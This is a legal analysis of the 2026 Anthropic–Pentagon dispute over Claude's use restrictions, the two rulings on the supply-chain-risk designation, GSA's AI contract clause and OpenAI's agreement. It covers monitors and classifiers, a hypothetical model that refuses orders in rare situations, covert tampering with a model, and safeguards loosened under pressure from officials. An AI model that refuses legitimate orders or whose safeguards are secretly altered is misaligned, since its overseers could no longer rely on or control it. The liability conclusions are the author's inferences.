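Company F turned down the NSA and stayed out of its program, but when Anthropic turned down the Pentagon in February 2026, the president ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and the Pentagon formally labeled the company a risk to national security. Two courts reviewed that label under different statutes and reached opposite results. Neither case was about tort liability, but the evidence in them includes what Anthropic told the government about Claude's dangers, which could matter a great deal in a liability suit if Claude ever hurt someone.

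### Restrictions the software did not enforce

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the facts, which are mostly undisputed. American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through other companies' platforms. That July the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic also had a Top Secret facility clearance, granted after 18 months of vetting.

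The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and requires customers to accept a usage policy. Claude Gov has weaker protections. Its monitor gives prompts a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Its usage policy permits offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It has always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means letting a weapon choose and attack targets without human approval.

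Both prohibitions are use restrictions. The court found that they were a "purely contractual limit", which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Anthropic also cannot directly see what the Pentagon does with the model. By contrast, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial model in 2025, Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with the agency to make the model usable for its mission.

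### An ultimatum with two threats

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every use restriction and accept a clause allowing any lawful use. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Hegseth's memo of January 9, 2026, then made the clause mandatory in the Pentagon's AI contracts.

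Between December and March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that using it for surveillance might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. On January 15 he explained that Anthropic's proposals came from its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Anthropic also objected on principle, because it thought existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with surveillance data and that dropping the two restrictions would betray the company's founding purpose. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

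Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that many other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that some uses are "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do".

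At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was ordering the designation and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed formal designations under two statutes on March 3. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days.

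### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's best argument is that officials who answer to the public should decide how the country uses force. Voters elect a president, who appoints the defense secretary, and Congress can forbid whatever it thinks the military should not do. If Congress has left a use of AI legal, a supplier like Anthropic, which nobody elected, overrides those officials by forbidding it. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, made this argument in a brief supporting the government. According to its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, it also argued that a supplier that can withhold, alter or set conditions on critical technology may create an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

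A Navy ship might be using Claude to rank incoming drones when a swarm arrives too fast for sailors to approve each shot. The captain could let the model control the guns, but the contract may forbid it. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions. Even if everyone at Anthropic wants the ship to survive, a captain who has to wait for a phone call, or who hesitates because the contract is unclear, is still in danger.

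The Pentagon also worried about the models themselves. It needs new versions to keep up with its rivals, and Anthropic trains each one. Nobody can fully explain why a large model behaves as it does, so tests might miss a tendency to refuse orders in rare situations. Judge Gregory Katsas said at a hearing in May, "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

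Michael also cited an incident in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

These are good reasons for the Pentagon to insist on its clause or buy from someone else. *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026) emphasizes that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Even the judge who ruled for Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could choose its AI supplier. It is harder to explain why the Pentagon also needed to formally designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Its best answer was that other contractors might build Claude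 into products they sell to the military, so ending its own agreement with Anthropic would not have removed Claude from its systems.

### The California judgment

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because each statute has its own route for review. In California, it challenged the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and the orders of February 27. Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked that designation and the orders in March. On August 27, she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims without a trial.

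Congress passed section 3252 after becoming concerned in 2010 that a global technology industry left military systems open to attack. The statute defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it, or otherwise subvert it. Lin held that the definition covers covert acts and hacks, so it does not apply to a company that openly insists on contract terms.

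The evidence of a sabotage risk was thin, consisting mainly of a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. Anthropic submitted unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new model before approving it. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version before delivery. Lin replied that many suppliers of military software could do the same, and that the Pentagon had no specific reason to suspect Anthropic.

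Lin also found procedural violations. The statute requires the secretary to determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available and to discuss them in a notice to Congress, but the record contained only boilerplate on that point. Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote it.

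On the constitutional claims, Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Michael had written in his memo that the risk had grown because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar military contractors from all business with Anthropic. Anthropic lost its claim that the president's order violated the separation of powers, and some of its claims against agencies that had done little or nothing to carry out the order.

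### The D.C. Circuit's judgment

The other designation rested on section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit exclusive power to review such decisions. Lee and colleagues report that in April the court refused to suspend the designation but acknowledged that the case raised "novel and difficult questions". On September 25 the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon.

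Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinions. Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that section 4713 covers risks from "any person", including the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product's design or operation to "deny" its function. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The majority also accepted that Hegseth could break with Anthropic completely rather than examine every contractor's use of Claude.

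The U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks* normally requires an agency to obtain a joint recommendation from two senior officials and give notice before it acts, with an exception for urgent national security needs. Anthropic argued that the Pentagon had claimed urgency without good reason. The majority held that any error was harmless, because the Pentagon sent Anthropic its evidence on March 19, considered the company's response, and in June refused to change its decision. The majority also rejected the First Amendment claim because it thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term.

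Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" appears in a list with words such as "sabotage", so it should cover only subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress did not mean the law to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". (The case summary in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* has her arguing that Anthropic did fit the definition, which is the opposite of what she wrote.)

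The two rulings are compatible on the statutes. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, which is narrower.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Can a supplier qualify if it is open about its terms and means no harm? | No, according to Lin | Yes, according to the D.C. Circuit majority |
| What happened to Anthropic's designation? | Lin set it aside on August 27, 2026 | The D.C. Circuit upheld it on September 25, 2026 |

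The majority has a fair textual point, since Congress used broader words in 2018 than in the earlier law. But every AI developer shapes its models through training, so almost any of them could qualify under this reading, and the main limit is the secretary's choice of whom to designate. The reasoning also fits the dispute poorly, because Anthropic had refused to delete two contract terms and nothing suggested that it had trained Claude Gov to enforce them.

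The courts disagree more directly about the government's motive. In the California case, the government said its concern about hidden changes to Claude existed "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment just by accepting the clause on February 27. If she was right, the D.C. Circuit majority's view that the refusal alone explains the exclusion is hard to defend.

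On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and gives an American company less protection than alleged foreign terrorist organizations receive. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the full court will take the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending when Morse wrote on November 20.

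In the California case, the government appealed Lin's temporary order to the Ninth Circuit, which paused the appeal at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled. For now, the section 4713 designation still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

### Deleting a clause changes no design

What these facts mean for liability is an inference from cases about older products and services.

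Suppose Anthropic had accepted the any-lawful-use clause and the Pentagon had used Claude Gov to control armed drones guarding a fuel depot in Arizona. One night the model mistakes a surveyor's tripod for a rifle, and a drone shoots the surveyor, who then sues Anthropic.

Dropping a use restriction does not change the product, so a plaintiff could not argue that the change caused a design defect or point to an earlier, safer version of Claude. She would have to argue that Claude was badly designed for use in weapons from the start, perhaps because it had no technical safeguard that required a person to approve each shot.

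Anthropic would have trouble answering that claim with the government contractor defense. An any-lawful-use clause is too vague to count as a specification, and nobody at the Pentagon would have decided to leave the approval step out of the design. The Pentagon tests each new Claude model with prompts that imitate real work, a more serious review than the Army gave 3M's earplugs, but those tests examine the model's answers more than its design. Anthropic would have a much stronger defense if officials had considered an approval step and rejected it in writing.

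The surveyor might instead argue that nobody should have let Claude fire without human approval. Anthropic could reply that the military made that decision, and *Hencely* suggests that state law may not be able to override decisions of that kind. The reply would be less convincing if she blamed the model's poor image recognition, which the Pentagon did not choose.

Keeping the restriction would have given Anthropic a better defense. If the Pentagon had used Claude to control the drones anyway, Anthropic could have argued that its customer broke an explicit agreement. This defense could still have failed, because Anthropic could have foreseen the misuse after the Pentagon asked for permission. But a jury would have found it harder to call Anthropic careless if it had refused permission and lost business as a result.

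Anthropic would probably also benefit from being unable to see how the Pentagon uses Claude. If the drones had aimed at harmless visitors on earlier nights, the Pentagon would have known and Anthropic might not have. The surveyor would then struggle to show that Anthropic had ignored warning signs.

### Amodei's emails as warning and evidence

Amodei's emails look a lot like the warning that the government contractor defense requires. Before the decision, he told a senior official in writing that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. The danger was clearly serious enough to influence the military's decision, which is the test the Second Circuit applied in the Agent Orange litigation. Hegseth's remark that other suppliers had never raised these concerns suggests that those suppliers might have no similar warning to show a court.

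The emails still might not be enough warning. A general statement that Claude is unreliable is less useful to the Pentagon than a test result showing, for example, that it mistakes tripods for rifles one time in forty. If Anthropic had such a result and withheld it, the emails would not cover that danger. They also describe the models of early 2026, so Anthropic would have to update its warning for each new version.

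If Anthropic had accepted the clause, the surveyor's lawyers would have wanted the jury to read the same emails. The emails would have shown that the company thought Claude was unfit to control weapons and then allowed that use for money. Amodei's public statement of February 26 would have been at least as damaging. In many states, a jury can award punitive damages against a company that knowingly disregards a serious danger.

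Anthropic's best reply would be that it had told the Pentagon everything it knew and left the choice to the officials responsible for it. That is a respectable answer to a complaint from the Pentagon, but the surveyor never received the warning or agreed to the risk.

The emails could become less harmful over time. If Anthropic accepted the clause in 2028 with a model that had passed demanding tests on armed drones, its opinion of a 2026 model would prove little. Anthropic should therefore keep a record of what improved between the two models. A developer could not point to such improvements if it changed its mind about the same model three days after an ultimatum.

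The emails and public statements might also affect Anthropic's competitors. In a failure-to-warn claim, someone hurt by another developer's model could cite Amodei's statement as evidence that the industry had reason to doubt that such models could control weapons safely. That developer could answer that its model was different and present its own test results.

The Pentagon's arguments in court could help either side in a liability case. The Pentagon described AI models as opaque and said that testing might miss hidden changes. A developer could quote this to argue that officials understood how unpredictable the models were, and that it therefore had less to warn them about. An injured person could answer that officials cannot meaningfully approve a design they say they do not understand. That answer would be weaker if officials had chosen the specific setting at issue.

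### What refusing avoids and what it costs

A developer that refuses a use usually avoids liability for it, because the Pentagon will turn to another supplier or do without. But Anthropic's two restrictions covered only a small part of what the military could do with Claude. Suppose Claude Gov misreads an intercepted message and reports that an apartment building is an enemy headquarters, and an officer orders a strike. Anthropic had always allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, so its refusal would not help the company defend itself if the victims' families sued.

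Calling Anthropic for an exception, as Michael described, could even have increased the company's exposure to liability. If the depot's commander had phoned and an Anthropic employee had approved the use of armed drones for one night, the surveyor could say that Anthropic had considered that specific operation and carelessly agreed to it. A developer that wants to limit its liability should make its restrictions clear enough that nobody has to ask it for permission during an operation.

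A rough calculation suggests that tort law alone would rarely justify refusing. Anthropic's agreement was worth up to $100 million a year. If it would have earned $20 million in profit on that, and allowing the two uses would have created a 1% chance each year of a $300 million judgment, then refusing would save $3 million a year in expected liability but lose $20 million in profit. Refusing would break even only if the chance of such a judgment were almost 7% a year. The true chance is probably low for military uses, since many victims would be foreigners who would find it hard to sue.

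The designation made Anthropic's refusal cost far more than the loss of one agreement. Anthropic estimated that the full set of government measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a non-military contract with the Food and Drug Administration. The estimate included the effect of Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors. The government no longer defends that ban, so the remaining exclusion should cost Anthropic less.

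Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a developer also cannot protect itself from designation by being honest about its safeguards. This is in tension with contractor liability law, which rewards disclosure. If a developer tells the Pentagon that it trained a model to refuse certain orders, the disclosure helps it in a later lawsuit, but the training could count as manipulation under section 4713. Henderson's reading would remove most of this tension, because a developer that disclosed a trained refusal would not be deceiving anyone.

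Hegseth's two threats would also have left Anthropic with different protection from lawsuits if they had worked. Only an order under the Defense Production Act would have let Anthropic invoke that act's liability shield. If it had accepted the clause to avoid a designation, a court would probably have treated its agreement as voluntary, and it would have faced the surveyor's lawsuit without the shield and with its own emails in evidence.

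## How the GSA clause and the OpenAI agreement divide responsibility

Anthropic never signed the any-lawful-use clause, but OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's move against Anthropic. A week later the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that agencies across the government use to make purchases, published a draft clause with a similar permission. If a model supplied on such terms hurts someone, the wording will affect what the developer can prove about who chose to omit a safeguard. No court appears to have applied contractor immunity to either text, so the conclusions about liability here are inferred from older cases.

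### A ban on refusals that did not require retraining

GSA's March 6 draft of *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government an irrevocable license to use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". Under the draft, the system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or the company behind the model. The draft specified that this rule should not be read "to require retraining of the model or alteration of model weights".

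The draft therefore treated the three kinds of safety restriction differently. A use restriction would have had no effect, because the clause overrode any conflicting policy or commercial terms. A runtime filter that enforced the developer's own policy would have had to stop blocking requests. A trained refusal could apparently have stayed, because removing it means changing the weights, even though an official using the model would see the same refusal whether it came from training or a filter.

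GSA did not define "discretionary". A filter that withholds personal records may implement a privacy statute, reflect the developer's own caution, or do both, and the developer would have had to decide which applied. The license had a similar gap. In *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026), the law firm Venable asked what would happen if a contractor disagreed with the government about which purposes are lawful.

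Suppose a federal wildlife agency buys a chatbot under the March wording to help its staff poison rats on an island off California. The developer's filter blocks every answer that contains a dose of poison, so the developer switches the filter off. The model then recommends a dose ten times too strong, and a birdwatcher who touches the bait becomes seriously ill. The birdwatcher sues the developer for switching off the filter.

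The developer could cite its contract's ban on refusals, which supports the government contractor defense better than an any-lawful-use clause alone would. But nobody at the agency had considered the dose filter. The developer could also have obeyed the clause by replacing the filter with one that checked each dose against the product's label and corrected any wrong dose. State law could require that check without contradicting the contract, so the defense would probably fail. In the Ninth Circuit it would fail anyway, because the product is not military.

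A developer that retrained the model to stop it from refusing would be in an even worse position, because the sentence about retraining would be good evidence that the government had not required the change.

The March draft allowed more precision because the agency and the contractor could jointly revise the license paragraph for a particular order. They could have named the dose filter and recorded why the agency wanted it off. The June draft had no equivalent and required the contracting officer's written authorization for any adjustment, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, an alert from the law firm Jenner & Block (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). Losing the joint revision may matter little for liability, since a signed authorization naming the filter is the evidence the developer would want to show a court.

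### What changed by October

The revision GSA published on June 17 limited the license to "the specific purposes and scope of work defined within the contract" or order, as quoted in Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). A developer's ban on a use unrelated to that work would no longer have conflicted with the license.

Lawyers disagreed about whether the ban on refusals remained. Pullin and colleagues reported that it was gone, but Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, listed it among the provisions that had stayed much the same. Pullin and colleagues are probably right. In the March license, the ban was attached to one of four listed rights, the right to enter data and receive outputs. Venable's summary of the June license lists only the other three.

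The final text took effect on October 19 as a class deviation, a departure from GSA's regulations that serves as policy until the agency withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. The clause applies when the government buys a large language model or a product in which one is a material feature, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). It does not apply to models that contractors use only internally. Like the drafts, it overrides conflicting contractor policies and terms of service. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes many changes from the June draft but does not report a return of the March license or the ban on refusals.

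The final clause specifies little about a model's design. It requires "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritize "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and acknowledge uncertainty. These are goals, like the air conditioner's cooling capacity in *Boyle*, and a developer could meet them with or without a particular filter. The softer wording does lower developers' risk of False Claims Act suits. The June draft required that a model "must be truthful", which no current model can guarantee, as the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) objected. A company that promised this while holding test results that showed many errors would have risked such a suit.

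The government may run its own tests for bias, truthfulness and safety, and may "suspend use of the LLM at any time". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thinks the accuracy language still leaves officials some room "to attempt to force the hand of a vendor" (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Such pressure would also weaken the developer's legal position, because if an official complains about a test result and hints at suspension, and the developer loosens a filter in response, it may have no order to rely on later.

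### Seven days to report a weaker guardrail

The clause is more useful to developers for the warnings it requires them to give. A contractor has seven days to tell the government about a material change that decreases "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints" or makes the model's outputs less truthful. Both drafts had similar rules. The government contractor defense requires a developer to have told officials about a danger, and a developer that complies with the clause will have a dated notice to show that it did.

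The notice might not show that officials approved anything, because the seven days run from when the contractor identifies the change, which may already be in use. If the wildlife agency received the notice, tested the new version and renewed the order, its decision would resemble the Army's continued purchases of Agent Orange, but not if the notice went unread. The June draft required 30 days' notice before planned material changes. The March draft required reasonable efforts to let agencies try a major new version for 30 days before the old one was withdrawn. Both would have made informed approval of an update easier to prove.

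A developer could also follow the reporting rule and still fail *Boyle*'s warning element, because the rule covers changes and the chatbot may have miscalculated doses from the start. Under the March draft, contractors had to provide information on known limitations and performance only when the government requested it. *Boyle* requires the warning even without a request, so a developer that knows about the dose errors should disclose them without being asked.

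The developer would not have needed to report the dose errors if the agency's own tests had already found them. But the March draft treated the agency's benchmarks and methods as government data that the agency did not have to share. According to Pullin and colleagues, the June draft required disclosure only when the government relied on a finding of bias to take action against a contractor. A developer might therefore have to go to court to get evidence that officials already knew about the errors.

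### Who pays under the GSA clause

The drafts made contractors pay the government's reasonable costs of decommissioning a model, or taking it out of service, after a termination for breach of the "unbiased AI principles", which are rules on truthfulness and political neutrality from a July 2025 executive order. The March draft set no cap on this liability. The June draft imposed it only if the contractor had received specific written notice and failed to fix the problem, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The draft also added a cap but left the percentage blank. The final clause caps liability at 25% of the affected order, so a contractor with an $8 million order would owe at most $2 million.

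None of that money would go to the birdwatcher. The March draft did not require either party to indemnify the other, and after *Hercules* a developer should not expect a court to infer an indemnity that the contract does not state.

An integrator that signs the clause may have bought the model on the developer's standard terms, and the clause cannot change those terms if the developer never agreed to it. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, whose members sell commercial products to the government, argued that its members would be liable for promises they had no power to keep. It asked GSA to excuse a contractor whose model supplier refuses to cooperate. The final clause requires "best efforts" to vet subcontractors and passes obligations down only to those that handle government data.

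It also drops the definition of "integrator", which might have helped injured people. The June draft, as Crowell & Moring describes it, defined the integrator as the company that configures a model for a particular use, including its guardrails. If the wildlife agency had bought its chatbot through an integrator, the birdwatcher could have cited that definition as evidence that setting the dose filter was the integrator's job. Without it, the integrator and the model's developer can more easily blame each other.

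### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI and the Pentagon negotiated their agreement in a few days, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later acknowledged that it was "rushed". Tillipman wrote in March that OpenAI had disclosed some of the agreement's language but not the full text or the type of contract.

The disclosed terms of the OpenAI agreement allow any lawful use. They address the most controversial uses by referring to existing rules on autonomous weapons, domestic surveillance, intelligence oversight and the military's role in law enforcement. OpenAI says the contract fixes those rules "as they exist today". If that works, the Pentagon could not loosen its autonomous weapons policy next year and apply the looser version to OpenAI's models. How it would work is hard to judge without the rest of the contract.

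The first version drew a backlash. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and some users boycotted ChatGPT. On March 2, Altman announced an amendment barring anyone, consistent with applicable laws, from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use its services.

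Tillipman doubts that the amendment binds the Pentagon to much. The reference to applicable laws lets the government interpret what those laws allow, whereas Anthropic reportedly wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself. The word "intentionally" may narrow the promise further. If an analyst asks a model to map the contacts of a smuggling ring abroad, and the model produces a detailed file on a dentist in Ohio who once treated a member, the Pentagon could say that it had kept its promise because the analyst was not trying to monitor an American. A definition of domestic surveillance that covered foreseeable by-products would close this gap.

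OpenAI mainly answers that it does not depend on the wording. It says the models run only in the cloud, and that it controls access and monitors use through what it calls its "safety stack". Its staff with security clearances stay involved, and it can run and update classifiers, programs that detect prohibited requests. On paper this is a stronger technical safeguard than Claude Gov's monitor, which could not block anything. OpenAI accepted weaker wording than Anthropic wanted but appears to have kept more practical control.

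Tillipman agrees that the safety stack may be the most meaningful protection in the deal, because it could stop a prohibited use as it happens. But a classifier could also block a lawful request, and the disclosed terms do not settle whether the permission for lawful use or the safeguard would then prevail. Hegseth's January memo favors the permission. Altman told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions", and said he hoped the government would want OpenAI's models "even if our safety stack annoys them".

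He also predicted that at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, would effectively tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." This is a competitor's guess, not evidence of the terms xAI accepted. A developer that took that position would have a weak defense in court, since it would probably have no record of warnings and no specific order.

### Keeping control means keeping responsibility

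Suppose a developer with terms like OpenAI's hosts a model that schedules the demolition of old artillery shells at an Army range in Utah. A classifier blocks any schedule that lacks confirmation that the surrounding land is empty. Officers complain that the classifier delays their work, so the developer's engineers make it less strict. A week later, a shell fragment hits a rancher nearby.

The developer chose the new setting, so it would struggle to blame the Army for the design. Its monitoring could also count against it. If its logs record officers repeatedly entering "land clear" within a second of being asked, the rancher's lawyers will argue that the developer should have noticed and acted. A supplier that could not see how the Army used its model would not face that argument. A developer that keeps its safeguards therefore has a reason to monitor them properly, though a cynical one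 might prefer not to monitor them at all.

The table compares the texts on four points that would matter in such a lawsuit.

| | GSA draft, March 2026 | GSA clause, October 2026 | OpenAI's disclosed terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design or permission? | Permission for any lawful purpose, with a general ban on policy-based refusals | General aims such as accuracy | Permission for any lawful use, with limits tied to existing law and policy |
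| Who may alter the safeguards? | The developer, which must end policy-based refusals but need not retrain | The developer, though the government can suspend use | OpenAI, which runs and updates the classifiers |
| Who must warn whom? | The contractor must report weaker guardrails, and known limitations on request | The contractor must report weaker guardrails | Not disclosed |
| Who pays? | The contractor pays some decommissioning costs, without a cap | The contractor pays some decommissioning costs, up to 25% of the order | Not disclosed |

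None of them contains the kind of instruction that protected the engine maker in *Getz*. A permission is weak protection because it leaves the developer free to keep the safeguard. If Utah law requires a check that the land is empty, the developer can keep its strict classifier and still let the Army use the model for every lawful purpose, so there is no conflict that would let federal law displace Utah's. But if an officer who had read the test results signed an order to turn off that classifier at that range, the developer could not obey both the order and Utah law.

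If the rancher argued only that nobody should let an AI model schedule demolitions, the permission would still help, as it might have helped Anthropic against the surveyor.

Precise orders have drawbacks too. Officers have to read test results before signing, which takes time, and Hegseth's memo describes delay as the greater danger. Precise orders can also leave the injured person without compensation, because the developer would be protected and the United States could probably invoke the discretionary-function exception. Under the vague wording, the rancher at least has someone to sue. The flexible language that the Pentagon prefers therefore leaves more of the legal risk with its suppliers, who have reason to charge for it.

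### Should contracts govern military AI?

Tillipman argues more broadly that procurement contracts are a poor way to make rules about surveillance and lethal force. A contract binds only those who sign it, and officials negotiate it without the public debate that a statute receives. OpenAI's surveillance terms changed after a public backlash, through a social media post by the company's chief executive rather than a formal review.

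Developers also have weak means of enforcing their terms. Under an ordinary federal contract, a company that disputes the government's conduct usually has to keep working and seek money afterward. Anthropic's 2025 agreement was an "other transaction", a type of deal outside the main procurement rules, and reporting suggests that other AI agreements are as well. The statute that governs ordinary contract disputes does not cover these deals, so a developer has only the remedies it negotiated. Even a right to end the agreement may not help. According to the *Washington Post*, the government planned to use its powers to keep Claude if Anthropic tried to withdraw it before a replacement was ready.

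There is still a reasonable case for setting these rules by contract. The parties can agree on a contract in days, while Congress may take years to pass a statute or never pass one. A classifier that the contract protects can block a request immediately, which a statute cannot do by itself. The GSA clause also received public debate. GSA took two rounds of comments, held a listening session and removed much of what critics had attacked. It adopted a definition of sensitive usage data close to one Tillipman had proposed. Will reports that she said "Hallelujah" in response to the removal of most references to the unbiased AI principles.

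That answer works well for civilian purchasing, although GSA put the clause into force before the formal rulemaking. It is a poor fit for the Pentagon's agreements, which had no comment period and cover much more dangerous uses.

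## The SAFETY Act and indemnity agreed in advance

A developer that relies on a contractor defense finds out whether it works only after someone has sued. Two American laws let a company arrange some protection from liability before it delivers anything. The SAFETY Act of 2002 limits what the seller of an anti-terrorism technology can owe after a terrorist attack. Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets the government promise to cover a contractor's losses from unusually dangerous work. No court appears to have applied either law to an AI model, so the AI examples in this section are inferences.

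### Designation and certification

Congress passed the SAFETY Act because it worried that the threat of lawsuits would keep useful security products off the market. A seller applies to the Department of Homeland Security, which typically decides within four months. The application covers how the technology works, evidence that it is effective, past sales, insurance and company finances, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *The SAFETY Act*.

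The lower level of approval is called designation. The statute (U.S. Code, *Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies*, 2023) covers products, services and information technology whose specific purpose is to prevent or detect terrorism or limit its harm. DHS considers how well the technology works, how large the seller's liability might be, and whether the seller would hold the product back without liability protection. A seller does not have to satisfy every criterion.

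Designation changes a later lawsuit in several ways:

- Victims must sue in federal court. In DHS's view, they can sue only the seller, not its suppliers or customers.
- The court cannot award punitive damages, and it subtracts whatever victims receive from sources such as their own insurance.
- The seller pays for pain and suffering only in proportion to its share of the blame.
- The seller's total liability for one attack cannot exceed the insurance that DHS requires it to carry.

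DHS cannot demand more insurance than the seller can buy without unreasonably distorting the product's price. The cap on the seller's liability therefore depends partly on what insurers will sell, and it may be far below the cost of the harm the product could cause.

Certification is the higher level, and only a designated technology can receive it. The seller gives DHS its safety and hazard analyses. DHS then reviews the design to decide whether the product will perform as intended, matches the seller's specifications and is safe for its intended use.

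A certified seller gets a presumption that the government contractor defense applies, even if its customer was a private company. Under *Boyle*, a supplier has to prove each element of the defense in court, but under the SAFETY Act the certificate is enough. Biagini (2015), in *OSAI Issues Guidance on the Government Contractor Defense for Certified Anti-Terror Technologies*, quotes DHS guidance that calls the certificate "the only evidence necessary" for a presumption of dismissal. Victims can defeat the presumption only by showing fraud or willful misconduct in what the seller told DHS, so a seller that left out a bad test result by mistake would probably keep its protection.

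The Department of Homeland Security's *Regulations Implementing the Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002* (2006) also take the position that Congress adopted the *Boyle* defense as courts understood it in 2002. If that is right, *Hencely* did not narrow the defense for certified sellers. A court could disagree, but DHS has a reasonable argument that a law meant to give sellers certainty should not change with each new ruling.

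### What happens to claims above the cap

Suppose a developer sells an Ohio stadium an AI model that scans security camera footage for people carrying weapons. DHS designates the model and requires the developer to carry $50 million of insurance. The model misses an attacker, and the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that the attack was terrorism. Victims prove $120 million in medical bills and lost wages and $60 million in pain and suffering. Their own insurers have paid $30 million. A jury puts 25% of the blame on the developer.

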